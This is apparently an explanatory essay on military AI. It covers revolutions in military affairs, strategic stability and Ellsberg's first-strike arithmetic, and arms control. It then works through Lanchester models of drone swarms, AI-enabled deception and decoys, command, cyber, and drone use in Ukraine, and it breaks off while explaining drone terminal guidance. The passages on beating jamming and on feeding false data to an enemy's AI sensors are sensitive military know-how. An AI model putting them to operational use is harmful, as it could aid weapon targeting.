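# Military AI: is it a revolution in military affairs, and what does it mean for strategic stability and arms control?

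## What are a revolution in military affairs, strategic stability and arms control?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once required human perception or judgment, such as spotting a tank in a photograph or steering a drone that has lost its radio link. Most of the debate about it draws on three older ideas. A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a change in which new technology, new ways of operating and new organisation together make older ways of fighting uncompetitive. Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have no pressing reason to strike first or to race for new arms. Arms control is cooperation between rivals to make war less likely or less terrible. Strategists developed all three ideas during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and had to decide what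 military force could still achieve.

### Where the idea of a revolution came from

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the Soviet General Staff in 1977, came to think that nuclear weapons were losing their military use. *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War* (FitzGerald, 1986) traces his reasoning through his articles and books. Each superpower had so many warheads, based in so many ways, that neither could destroy the other's arsenal in a single strike, and the surviving warheads would be enough for devastating retaliation. Meanwhile, non-nuclear weapons were improving fast. In 1984 Ogarkov predicted that their destructive power would rise at least tenfold and approach that of weapons of mass destruction (quoted in the summary of *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, by the Washington defence research institute CSBA).

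Soviet writers called the force they expected the reconnaissance-strike complex. Sensors would watch a wide area, a computerised command network would pass on the targets they found, and long-range guided weapons would hit those targets before they moved. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, explains that this prospect alarmed Soviet planners because their plans for a war in Europe relied on superior numbers and successive waves of troops, and the new American weapons undercut both.

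The Americans were building this force while the Soviets theorised about it. Andrew Marshall's Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon staff that studied long-term military competition, picked up the Soviet writings in the 1970s. It concluded that the United States should invest further in the new systems because they worried the Soviets. In 1991 Marshall asked Andrew Krepinevich, an army officer on his staff, to find out whether the Soviets were right. Krepinevich's assessment circulated in the Pentagon in July 1992 and was later published as *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002). It concluded that the Soviets were probably right and that the change was in its early stages. The title used the Soviet term, but the office later preferred "revolution in military affairs" because too many readers had taken the older phrase to mean a revolution in technology.

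Krepinevich's definition has four elements, which also serve as tests: new technology, new military systems that use it, new operating concepts (ideas about how to fight with those systems) and changed organisation. He presented the argument to a wider public in *Cavalry to Computer*, a 1994 article in The National Interest. He wrote that a revolution requires all four elements, and that together they often increase military effectiveness tenfold or more.

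The fall of France in 1940 is his best case for the last two elements. British and French armoured forces roughly equalled the German ones in size and quality, and both sides had modern aircraft and radios. But the Germans had spent the interwar years working out how to use them together, and had built formations to do it, such as the panzer division, in which tanks no longer had to keep pace with men on foot. France fell in six weeks, which a comparison of tank numbers would not have predicted.

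The 1991 Gulf War popularised the idea of an RMA, and many people took the war as proof that the revolution had happened. Wirtz (2025) recalls in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* that American precision weapons disabled Iraq's military command, and that satellite navigation let armoured divisions cross a trackless desert and surprise the Republican Guard. The ground fighting lasted about 100 hours. By 1994 the Pentagon had a steering group for RMA work, headed by Marshall, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Marshall at the Revolution*.

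Krepinevich did not consider the Gulf War a revolution in military affairs. American forces had not dramatically changed their doctrine or adopted a major new kind of organisation, so the war did not meet two of his four criteria. The hardware was also less new than it looked on television. The United States had dropped about nine thousand laser-guided bombs on Southeast Asia in its 1972 "Linebacker" air operations, roughly as many as in the Gulf. Krepinevich called the Gulf War a precursor war and compared it to Cambrai in November 1917, where nearly five hundred British tanks broke the German lines within hours but the British command had no plan for what to do next.

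The concept has always had critics. Air & Space Forces Magazine complained that the change was not sudden enough to be called a "revolution". Krepinevich's answer was that the size of the change matters, and that the passage from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships took about half a century. The strategist Colin Gray made a harder objection in 1996, which Wirtz reviews. Enemies adapt to whatever worked last time, and technology spreads, faster when it comes from the commercial sector. An army that depends on information also becomes vulnerable to its loss. Gray accepted that information technology might alter how wars are fought, but he doubted that anyone's advantage would last.

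The definition is also loose. Krepinevich counted as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century, including one driven by railways, telegraphs and rifled guns. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, sets a higher bar in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026). He argues that railways and the telegraph transformed logistics and command but left the logic of battlefield doctrine largely intact, whereas in a true revolution, forces that keep to the old methods stop being competitive at all. Both men stress concepts and organisation over machines, yet they classify the same episode differently. There is no agreed way to quantify military effectiveness, so the four tests work better as a checklist than as a measurement. Anyone can see whether an army has created new kinds of unit, but they can hardly measure a "tenfold gain" before a war tests it.

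### Strategic stability

Strategic stability also rests on Ogarkov's starting point, that neither side could escape retaliation. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, divides strategic stability into crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability means that fear of being attacked does not push either side to attack first during a confrontation. Arms-race stability means that neither side has a strong incentive to build up its forces in response to a rival's build-up or in anticipation of one.

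Both rest on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. This depends on how many weapons would survive the attack and whether leaders could still order their use. A state with a thousand missiles on exposed pads at known locations may have a weaker second strike than a state with a few submarines that nobody can find. Counterforce attacks target an enemy's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. A counterforce attack meant to leave the enemy unable to retaliate effectively is called a disarming strike. Ogarkov said in 1984 that, paradoxically, the nuclear powers' ability to destroy an opponent kept growing while their chance of disarming one kept shrinking.

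Arms-race stability can fail without any crisis. When Britain launched the all-big-gun battleship HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made earlier battleships obsolete, including its own. Germany responded, and by 1910 it had partly offset the British lead. Krepinevich uses this example to show how briefly a technological advantage lasts, but it also shows how one side's improvement gives the other a reason to build.

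Some writers define strategic stability more broadly. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 roundtable of strategists, describes it as mutual deterrence in which neither rival has a rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. This definition also covers wars already under way, and cyber or conventional attacks that might cripple a nuclear force without a nuclear explosion. None of these definitions equates stability with peace. Two states that are confident neither will start a nuclear war may feel freer to hurt each other by lesser means, which strategists call the stability-instability paradox. The introduction offers this paradox as one interpretation of the war in Ukraine, where Russia invaded and the West sent advanced weapons, but both avoided a direct clash.

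### A simple model of a crisis

The usual explanation for why a country would start a nuclear war that both sides would lose is that it fears the other side is about to start one. Simple arithmetic can make that fear precise. The version here simplifies the one in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960). Daniel Ellsberg was then an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force.

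Take a government that must either strike now or wait. If it strikes first, it expects a loss F, mainly from whatever retaliation the enemy can still deliver. If it waits and the enemy strikes, it expects a loss L, normally larger than F. If it waits and nothing happens, it loses nothing. It believes with probability p that the enemy will strike. Waiting therefore costs p × L on average, striking costs F, and a government that wants the smaller expected loss strikes if

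F < p × L, or equivalently, if p > F ÷ L.

The threshold is F ÷ L, which Ellsberg called the "critical risk". Suppose L is 100. If F is 80, because the enemy could still do terrible damage after a first strike, the threshold is 0.8, and the government strikes only if it thinks an enemy attack is more than 80% likely. If F is 30, the threshold drops to 0.3. A government that puts the chance of attack at 50% waits in the first case and strikes in the second, though its leaders are no more aggressive or afraid. If a first strike would save nothing, so that F equals L, waiting is at least as good as striking, however sure the government is that an attack is coming. Secure second-strike forces make a crisis more stable because each side's surviving weapons keep the other side's F high.

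Ellsberg also considered the margin between waiting and striking. With p at 0.1 and L at 100, waiting has an expected loss of 10, which is 70 points better than striking when F is 80 but only 20 points better when F is 30. When the margin is wide, waiting can remain the better choice even after bad news, and Ellsberg expected a wide margin to make leaders more careful about false alarms and unauthorised acts.

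His main example was a proposal to put American intermediate-range missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites, which he thought could weaken deterrence. A surprise attack could destroy these missiles on the ground, so they would add little to Soviet losses after a Soviet first strike, but a great deal if the Americans fired first. In invented numbers, the Soviet F might rise from 80 to 82 and L from 100 to 164, which would lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5. The missiles would also make an American first strike more rewarding, and Soviet leaders, knowing this, would raise their estimate of p. Ellsberg preferred weapons that are hard to destroy and do little for a first strike, such as missiles on submarines.

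Thomas Schelling, another economist, studied that last step, in which p itself changes, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). He asked whether two rational rivals could reason their way into war, each fearing an attack because the other feared one, so that a small initial suspicion multiplied. Ellsberg thought this interaction mattered most when both sides' thresholds were low. A suspicion of 0.2 has to grow only a little to become a reason to attack when the threshold is 0.3, but much more when it is 0.8.

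The model leaves out the harm a government may suffer while waiting in peace. A government that is losing a conventional war or facing an uprising may dread waiting for reasons unrelated to nuclear attack. If waiting in peace brings a loss of 50 rather than zero, with F at 80 and L at 100, the threshold falls from 0.8 to (80 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50), or 0.6. The estimates may also be wrong. Ellsberg listed miscalculation, impulsive or erratic behaviour and unauthorised action by subordinates among the ways deterrence could fail even when the calculation favours waiting. The 2026 roundtable goes further and calls the assumption of rationality untenable, since hurried people under stress fall back on mental shortcuts. The model also excludes limited nuclear strikes, because it allows only all-out attack or waiting.

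Ellsberg's framework also describes a single decision, whereas rivals coexist for generations. RAND analysts later suggested treating first-strike stability as the likelihood that nobody launches a large nuclear attack over a long period, such as a century. Over a hundred years, even a constant risk of 1% a year would accumulate to about 63%. Ellsberg claimed only that his framework helped people ask useful questions.

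### Arms control

Enemies have a reason to cooperate if each side's safety depends partly on how safe the other feels. Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin based their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control* on this idea. They counted as arms control any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive if it comes, or less costly to prepare for. This includes disarmament, but also confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and promises to announce missile tests, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons.

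The approach was new when Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, described a widespread change in thinking over the previous year or so, due largely to governments' attention to surprise attack. He argued that a country can adopt safeguards against surprise as part of its military policy, without renouncing that policy. A general might selfishly want the enemy's missiles to be secure, because an enemy with secure missiles can safely wait.

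So fewer weapons are not always safer. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) makes this point about limits on missile numbers. Suppose a state needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the state owns 200, an attacker can cut that to 100 by firing one missile at each, or 200 in all. If it owns 400, the attacker needs two for each, or 800. If it owns 800, the attacker needs three for each, or 2,400. A treaty limiting each side to 200 would therefore leave either with enough missiles for a disarming strike, while under a limit of 400, an attacker would need twice its legal arsenal.

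Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) came to a similar view in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, which compared how badly each side would fare by striking first and by waiting, given the American and Soviet forces of the day. They found no undue instability. They concluded that cuts alone would do little to improve stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapon and the way each side bases them matter more than the totals. Cuts can still be worthwhile because they save money and can limit the damage if war comes, but these goals of arms control can conflict with the goal of stability.

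Arms control agreements also have to hold up when one side suspects the other of cheating. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles, which inspectors could count and watch being destroyed. The United States still withdrew in 2019, after years of deadlock over alleged Russian violations.

### What military AI does

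AI is much harder to count. Boulanin and colleagues call it an umbrella term for computing techniques that can give some form of cognitive ability to many other technologies, and they repeat a comparison of AI to electricity. AI is a general-purpose technology, like the engine or the transistor, and armed forces use it in several quite different ways.

The most established military use of AI is recognition. Engineers train a program on many examples until it can pick out a vehicle in a satellite image or a submarine's sound in ocean noise. Data fusion combines such detections, so that a radar track, a radio intercept and a photograph become one entry on a map. Wirtz cites Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs, and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, as saying that AI now processes huge amounts of data from many sources to identify and follow targets in real time.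 A decision-support system sorts the information, proposes targets or recommends actions, and leaves the formal decision to a person.

AI also guides weapons and uncrewed vehicles. Autonomous weapon systems go furthest: once activated, they select and attack targets without further human action, though diplomats still dispute the exact definition. But a drone may use little or no AI, and some of the most consequential military AI is used only in offices. Many of the drones for which the war in Ukraine is known are simple machines that a human pilot flies through a video link, and Zagorodnyuk calls the role of autonomy growing "but still uneven".

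Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are mostly tools for office work. Staff officers can use them to summarise reports, draft orders and sketch possible courses of action. They can also use them to simulate wars. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 simulate confrontations between the United States and China under different assumptions, including an expanded American arsenal and a Chinese nuclear strike on Guam. The runs also varied factors such as the cohesion of alliances and the leaders' appetite for risk. When Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2020, an AI system typically did one narrow task, but a single language model can now do all this staff work and also write software.

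Much of this technology comes from civilian companies. This is an old pattern, and Krepinevich noted that the first European cannon-founders borrowed their method from the casting of church bells. But a finished cannon looked nothing like a bell, whereas a program that finds trucks in satellite images may differ very little from one that finds missile launchers. The various uses could also push a crisis in different directions. Software that locates hidden missiles could lower an attacker's F, and better protection for those missiles could raise it. A warning system could move p either way, depending on whether it filters out false alarms or creates them.

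## How could AI change the way wars are fought?

AI has so many military uses that its effects are easier to judge one kind of contest at a time. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) examined quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they assumed that AI removes human brainpower as a bottleneck. An armed force would then never run short of pilots, photo analysts or planners, though it could still run short of aircraft, information and time.

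The researchers call their assessment preliminary. They conclude that the US military should look for ways to use AI that exploit mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to reach them. They also expect forces that simply add AI to existing methods to lose to forces that rethink those methods.

### Quantity against quality

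For decades the Pentagon has preferred small numbers of excellent, expensive weapons. An F-35 fighter costs about $80 million. Part of the price of any crewed aircraft pays for equipment that keeps the pilot alive, such as an ejection seat and life support, and the pilot also needs long training. A robotic aircraft needs none of this equipment, and an air force could store it for years like a missile. The political scientist Michael Horowitz calls large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons "precise mass".

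The RAND researchers used Lanchester's square law to estimate how many cheap aircraft can beat a smaller number of good ones. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out the law during the First World War. It assumes that each side's losses at any moment depend on how many enemies are still shooting and how effective each of them is. In the RAND example, 300 jets fight 950 simple drones, and each jet is nine times as effective as a drone.

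Suppose each drone destroys 0.01 jets a minute and each jet destroys 0.09 drones. In the first minute the jets destroy 27 drones, or 2.8% of the swarm, and the drones destroy 9.5 jets, or 3.2% of the jet force. The jets kill more aircraft but shrink faster in proportion, so their firepower also fades faster, and the gap widens until no jets remain. Numbers count twice, because the larger side fires more shots and also has more aircraft among which the enemy must spread its own. Fighting strength is therefore quality times number squared:

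jets: 9 × 300² = 810,000

drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

*Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) shows in general form that the difference between the two strengths stays constant throughout the battle. When the last jet falls, the drones' strength is therefore 92,500, and its square root gives about 304 survivors. The 300 jets have destroyed 646 drones, or about 2.2 each. ScienceBlog describes the jets as able to kill nine aircraft for every one they lose, but in this model that happens only when the two sides are equal in number.

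The factor of nine is roughly the advantage that the RAND researchers credit to Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, over the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. Three times as many Mustangs would have cancelled it, since three squared is nine. The researchers suggest that no side is likely to do much better against a sophisticated opponent, but one pairing from 1945 is weak evidence for a general limit. Vernon, in *Imagining the Drone Air Force*, notes that air battles more often end at 10 or 20 to 1 than evenly, and credits the F-15 with 104 kills and no losses. Such scores also reflect better pilots, radar support and sometimes weak opponents, so they do not translate directly into a quality factor. But if the factor were 20, the swarm would need about 1,340 drones to match its opponent.

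The other important input is price. The RAND researchers estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, the 950 drones would cost a third less than the 300 jets they defeat. This is striking because a side that relied on numbers used to have to spend more in total. If both sides spent the same amount, the jets would need a quality factor of 22 (4.7 squared) to draw.

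The savings are less clear for fighter aircraft. In *CCA Signals a New Era in AI-Driven Air Combat*, the Washington think tank CSIS cites an official estimate of $25–30 million for each of the US Air Force's planned robotic fighters. That is about a tenth of the original estimate for a next-generation crewed jet, but about a third of the price of an F-35. At a third of the price, 950 robotic fighters would cost slightly more than 300 F-35s. They would also save money on pilot training, but an air force could easily lose the price advantage if it kept adding better sensors and engines.

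### Where the square law fails

The drones also win only narrowly. Losing just over a tenth of their effectiveness would be enough for the jets to win, and the law's assumptions leave out several things that could cause such a loss. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) states that the law applies when all the fighters are exposed to one another, everyone can aim at an enemy and neither side gets reinforcements.

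If the battle breaks up into one-on-one duels, the extra drones must wait to fight, so strength no longer grows with the square of number. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) gives the linear law for this case, in which strength is quality times number. The jets then have a strength of 2,700 against the drones' 950, and win with about 194 jets left. Real battles probably fall somewhere between the two laws, and the drones win only if the battle is very close to the square law. If strength grew with number to the power 1.8 instead of 2, the jets would win.

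A commander also cannot easily bring 950 aircraft into one fight. If the drones arrive in two waves of 475, each wave has a strength of only 225,625, and the jets defeat both with about 200 aircraft left. Beating the jets would take four such waves, or 1,900 drones. The side that can build more aircraft can therefore still win by sending reinforcements. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, puts Ukraine's production capacity at four million drones a year, though most are far simpler than a robotic fighter.

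Jamming can weaken a swarm without destroying any drones. *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a talk Scharre (2024) gave after visiting Ukrainian drone developers and pilots, explained that the human-piloted drones common in Ukraine are useless without their radio link, so both sides jam it. A drone that can navigate and finish its attack on its own remains useful when the link is jammed. This is one of the main ways AI, as opposed to cheap manufacturing, affects the contest between quantity and quality.

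Davis's more basic objection to the square law is that Lanchester had in mind a steady stream of bullets and shells, each doing a little damage, whereas missiles and attack drones arrive in salvos and the defender can shoot some of them down. Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, wrote separate equations for salvos. If a group of ships can stop ten missiles at once, a salvo of ten does nothing, but a salvo of twenty scores ten hits and may leave nobody to fire back. A weaker fleet that spreads out and fires first can therefore destroy a stronger one. Davis concludes that troops must stay dispersed while enemy drones can reach them, gather briefly to take an objective, and scatter again.

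He still expects cheap weapons to dominate. By his figures, one Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 small attack drones, so even if nine in ten drones fail, the same money buys thirteen hits. He also calculates that an operator flying one drone at a time could attack an approaching M1A2 tank six times before the tank's gun was within range of the operator.

Recent simulations of drone swarms suggest that range can matter more than numbers. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), when the range of the defenders' weapons was below a critical threshold, the attackers were as effective as a force 10 to 100 times larger, probably because they could steer around the defenders while staying out of range.

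The answers also depend heavily on how the modeller treats losses. The simplest model in *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) estimated that 21 defenders were needed, but in that model destroyed drones kept influencing how the others moved, an error the researchers call "ghost herding". Two models that corrected the error gave 52 and 65, so an air force that relied on a single model to decide how many drones to buy could be wrong by a factor of three. When the researchers moved a 10% advantage in weapon range from the attackers to the defenders, the two corrected estimates fell to 37 and 30.

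### Hiding against finding

A swarm can attack only what its sensors find, and AI clearly helps the side searching for targets. Satellites and drones collect more images than analysts can view, but recognition software and data fusion can process them all. Scharre expects a "more transparent, and more lethal" battlefield, where forces find it increasingly hard to hide and must put more effort into camouflage, deception and decoys.

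Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, thinks that AI may help forces hide more than it helps their enemies find them. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue in *Military Deception* that American planners spent decades hoping for a complete view of the battlefield, but that technologies for misleading an enemy now appear to have the advantage. Geist is also one of the RAND report's seven authors, so its similar conclusion is not independent support for his view.

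Part of the case is mathematical. Suppose three sensors each record the same ten vehicles, and software must work out which detections show the same vehicle. There are about 13 trillion ways to match them. If the enemy adds ten convincing decoys, that rises to a number with 37 digits. Combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", which means roughly that the work needed to guarantee the best answer can grow extremely fast as the problem gets larger. The RAND researchers infer that even a superintelligent AI could not always sort real targets from false ones in time.

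But a problem can be NP-hard and still have good approximate solutions. Planning delivery routes is NP-hard too, yet delivery companies find routes that are good enough. NP-hardness helps a hiding army only if it can make the enemy's particular search problem difficult, usually by using decoys. Suppose an army has 20 real rocket launchers and 200 decoys. The enemy's software recognises 90% of the real launchers and mistakes 10% of the decoys for real ones. It reports 38 launchers, but only 18 are real, so more than half of the weapons fired at them are wasted. If better AI cuts the error on decoys to 1%, the software reports 20 launchers, of which 18 are real. To restore the earlier confusion, the army now needs 2,000 decoys, or decoys that are much harder to distinguish from real launchers.

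Burdette and colleagues imagine AI helping forces hide as well. Their "fog of war machines" would direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, move troops when no satellite was overhead, generate fake radio traffic, and sometimes reveal real units to add to the confusion. According to ScienceBlog, deception has succeeded rather haphazardly in the past, often through talented amateurs, as with the phantom armies that misled Germany before D-Day. Software could plan deception continuously and keep thousands of false signals consistent with one another.

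China's army is already training to deceive an opponent's AI. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, describe troops learning to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed false data into an opponent's systems and to swamp its computers with noise. The troops also practise noticing when their own machines are wrong. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reports that American officials say the information environment is already less transparent than it used to be and that AI will make it worse.

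Deception has limits, though. Cheap weapons make being fooled matter less, because an attacker with enough drones can hit all 220 objects and accept the waste. Davis doubts that a fully transparent battlefield will ever exist, given bad weather, jamming and deception, but he also thinks it will be extremely hard to gather a large force unseen. An enemy can notice an army assembling without identifying every truck, whereas an attacker who hopes to disarm a nuclear power must find almost every missile. Many valuable targets also cannot move, and a power station is much harder to hide than a rocket launcher. Compton (2026), in *Emerging Warfare Dynamics in the Algorithmic Age*, expects AI to shift targeting away from tanks and aircraft and towards critical points across a whole society.

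### Centralised against decentralised command

The RAND researchers expect mission command, in which commanders set goals and subordinates decide how to achieve them, to last. They do not expect an AI that plans for every unit to replace junior commanders, or drones that plan for themselves to replace headquarters. In their view, commanders mainly lack information, which better reasoning does not supply. A platoon leader may know that the bridge ahead has collapsed, while headquarters knows that the neighbouring brigade is about to withdraw. AI can help both of them use what they know, but neither learns what the other knows unless a message gets through.

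The argument is strongest where communications are poor. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises the US military to assume that most future operations will have poor communications or none. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that the traditional large, central staff is vulnerable because China plans to disrupt American command with cyberattacks, jamming and long-range strikes. It recommends smaller staffs supported by AI agents (programs that carry out a chain of tasks on their own), which could cut the time some decisions take from days to minutes.

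AI can also make the communications link between headquarters and the front more useful. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) treats the difference between what headquarters and the front know as the basis of mission command. It proposes using AI to condense reports from the field and to turn them into short, usable guidance for units at the front. A unit whose radio link is too weak to send an hour of video could then send a few lines of text. However, the summary could leave out a crucial detail.

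But where connections are good, the same tools may shift decisions to senior commanders. In August 2026, NATO's command for operations declared its version of the Maven Smart System fully operational, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). Maven is software from the American company Palantir that combines battlefield data. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) notes that US commanders used the language model Claude through Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. A general who can see every unit on one screen will be tempted to direct every unit. Mission command has always depended on senior commanders' restraint, which AI does not provide.

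Scharre and others expect machines to act faster than people can follow. Lacey (2026) argues in *Humanity's Last Order* that this speed would make the commander's intent decisive. The intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, which subordinates use when the plan no longer fits. Human officers fill the gaps in it using training and common sense. A commander who gave it to a machine would have to trust the machine to fill them as an officer would, with no time to check.

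### Cyber offence against cyber defence

Cyber attackers have usually had the easier task, because they need to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code while defenders must protect everything. The RAND researchers think AI could reduce this advantage if it helps programmers write better code from the start. Suppose a system has 100 exploitable flaws and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each. The attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one. If AI removes 90 of the flaws before anyone installs the software, that chance falls to about 10%.

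The attacker can use AI as well. If it raises the chance of finding each flaw to 5%, the improved system falls 40% of the time, and the old one with 100 flaws almost always. So it matters a great deal whether defenders repair or replace their software before attackers can search it with AI. Defenders may be too late for aircraft and warships, which stay in service for decades with software that people wrote long ago. AI systems are also new targets. A program that monitors a whole network needs access to all of it, and an enemy who takes over the program gets that access too.

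Cyber resilience therefore requires a force to keep intruders out and to be able to keep fighting after an attack succeeds. This gives it another reason to prefer units that can work without headquarters.

### Prediction and judgement

An older argument casts doubt on the assumption that human intelligence will stop being a limit. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay set it out in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) and developed it in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). According to Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, they divide a decision into data, which describe the situation; prediction, which fills in what the data do not show directly, such as whether a truck is carrying rockets; judgement, which determines what matters and how much; and action, which carries out the choice.

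Machine learning makes prediction easier, and Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. In the same way, when a product becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap cars raise the value of roads.

A program might estimate an 80% chance that a truck near a school is carrying rockets. A commander who thinks wrongly destroying a civilian truck is twice as bad as letting a rocket truck escape would fire, because firing makes sense above 67%. A commander who thinks it is nine times as bad would wait, because the threshold is then 90%. A better program would change the 80% estimate, but the commanders would still have to decide how to weigh the two mistakes.

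The companies that develop AI often have plentiful data and a clear goal, such as selling more books, but armies at war may have neither. Wars are rare, each differs from the last, the enemy tries to corrupt the data, and allies or ministries may disagree about what they want. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect armed forces that adopt AI to become more complex, because they will need more people to manage data and settle arguments over goals. They also expect enemies to attack data and judgement directly. They foresee uncertainty, friction and lasting controversy rather than fast robotic wars with quick winners.

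Their article treats AI as better statistical prediction, but AI agents now do more than predict. In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) describe an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada that was given the job in 2025 of building courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. Such plans already contain judgements, such as how many losses a bridge is worth. In a paper on international security, OpenAI suggests that general systems able to plan, reason and coordinate may prove more important than specialised military AI.

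Goldfarb and Lindsay's economic argument still works if people remain the only source of judgement, but it works less well if a machine offers an adequate substitute at almost no cost. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, cites evidence of "cognitive surrender", in which people hand tiring and uncertain thinking over to a model. He also had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini compete against one another in strategic contests, and he imagines governments whose AI agents trade dozens of moves a day while leaders are afraid to interrupt. He calls his experiments anecdotal because they covered only a few scenarios. They show that models can act as strategists, but not that they do it well or that a government would let them.

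Users may not know when a model's advice is reliable either. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), an official at one AI company said that the company had never validated its model for compiling target lists and could not see how the military was using it. Deciding how far to trust such a list also requires the kind of judgement Goldfarb and Lindsay had in mind.

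Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, goes much further than Mazarr. He expects AI to exceed human cognition within a decade or less and to overturn strategic thought immediately and completely, which would leave little room for any human judgement. The RAND researchers reply that no intelligence can analyse information it does not have. This supports Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument about data more than their argument about judgement. An agent may learn to weigh risks as well as a general does, but it still needs to know what is inside the truck. It can send a drone to look, but the enemy can jam the drone or fill the road with identical trucks.

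## What has AI done in recent wars?

Most of the evidence about AI in combat comes from Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. In all three wars, armed forces used AI alongside drones, missiles and data networks that can work without it. Those forces also supplied most of the figures, which give a fair idea of how many drones a country built or targets it struck, but a much poorer one of how many strikes depended on AI.

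### Drones in Ukraine

Zagorodnyuk reports that Ukraine made and deployed four million drones in 2025. Most were small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by video link. Drone units make up 20% of Ukraine's military personnel but, by his figures, cause more than 80% of enemy casualties. Russia has sent almost a thousand long-range attack drones in a single night to exhaust Ukraine's air defences.

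*High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems* (Mandle, 2026), a US Army War College essay, suggests a much smaller effect on vehicles. According to the essay, FPV drones reportedly destroy only 10–15% of vehicles, and most FPV strikes hit vehicles that a mine or an anti-tank missile has already stopped.

Both figures can be right because they count different things. Casualties are people, and a charge that barely dents a tank can kill a soldier in the open. Zagorodnyuk also counts everything drone units do, while Mandle counts only FPV drones. Suppose ten armoured vehicles attack with 80 soldiers aboard. Mines stop seven of the vehicles, missiles stop two and an FPV drone destroys one. Drones then chase the soldiers who climb out, and cause 50 of the 60 casualties. Drones destroyed 10% of the vehicles and caused 83% of the casualties, although far fewer soldiers would have been on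 foot without the mines.

Mandle's figure is probably older too, since the essay is dated August 2026 but looks ahead to peace talks in 2025. In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the British defence institute RUSI estimated that small drones of all types accounted for 60–70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. They also estimated that 60–80% of Ukraine's FPV drones never reached their target, and that most that hit an armoured vehicle failed to destroy it. So the share of vehicle losses attributed to drones depends heavily on whether damaged vehicles are counted and which types of drone are included.

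The casualty figure comes from a former Ukrainian minister, who gives no breakdown. Drone crews film their attacks, so their results are easier to count than those of mines or shells. Ukraine also gives units points for hits they can confirm on video, and units can exchange these points for equipment. Both practices could inflate the share of casualties attributed to drones.

Neither figure measures the effect of AI. Zagorodnyuk writes that much of the "intelligence" behind drone warfare is still human. He credits much of the drones' precision to Delta, a Ukrainian network that combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and individual soldiers on a shared map. Delta can cut the time between spotting a target and attacking it to minutes, sometimes seconds. A drone with a short flight time is far more useful when its pilot already knows where to go, and much of that benefit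 comes from connecting people.

### When jamming cuts the link

AI has a more distinct role in the last few hundred metres of an attack, where a pilot is most likely to lose contact with the drone. Trees or buildings block the radio signal as the drone drops behind them, and jammers are often close to the vehicles they protect.

Terminal guidance lets a drone finish an attack on its own. While the radio link still works, the pilot draws a box around the target on the screen, and software on the drone stores that part of the image. The software then searches each new camera frame for the best match and measures how far it is from where the drone is aiming. If the target appears 40 pixels too far to the left, the drone turns left to close the gap, and it repeats this correction many times a second until it hits. Once the pilot has marked the target, the drone needs neither the radio link nor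 satellite navigation, so a jammer can no longer stop it.

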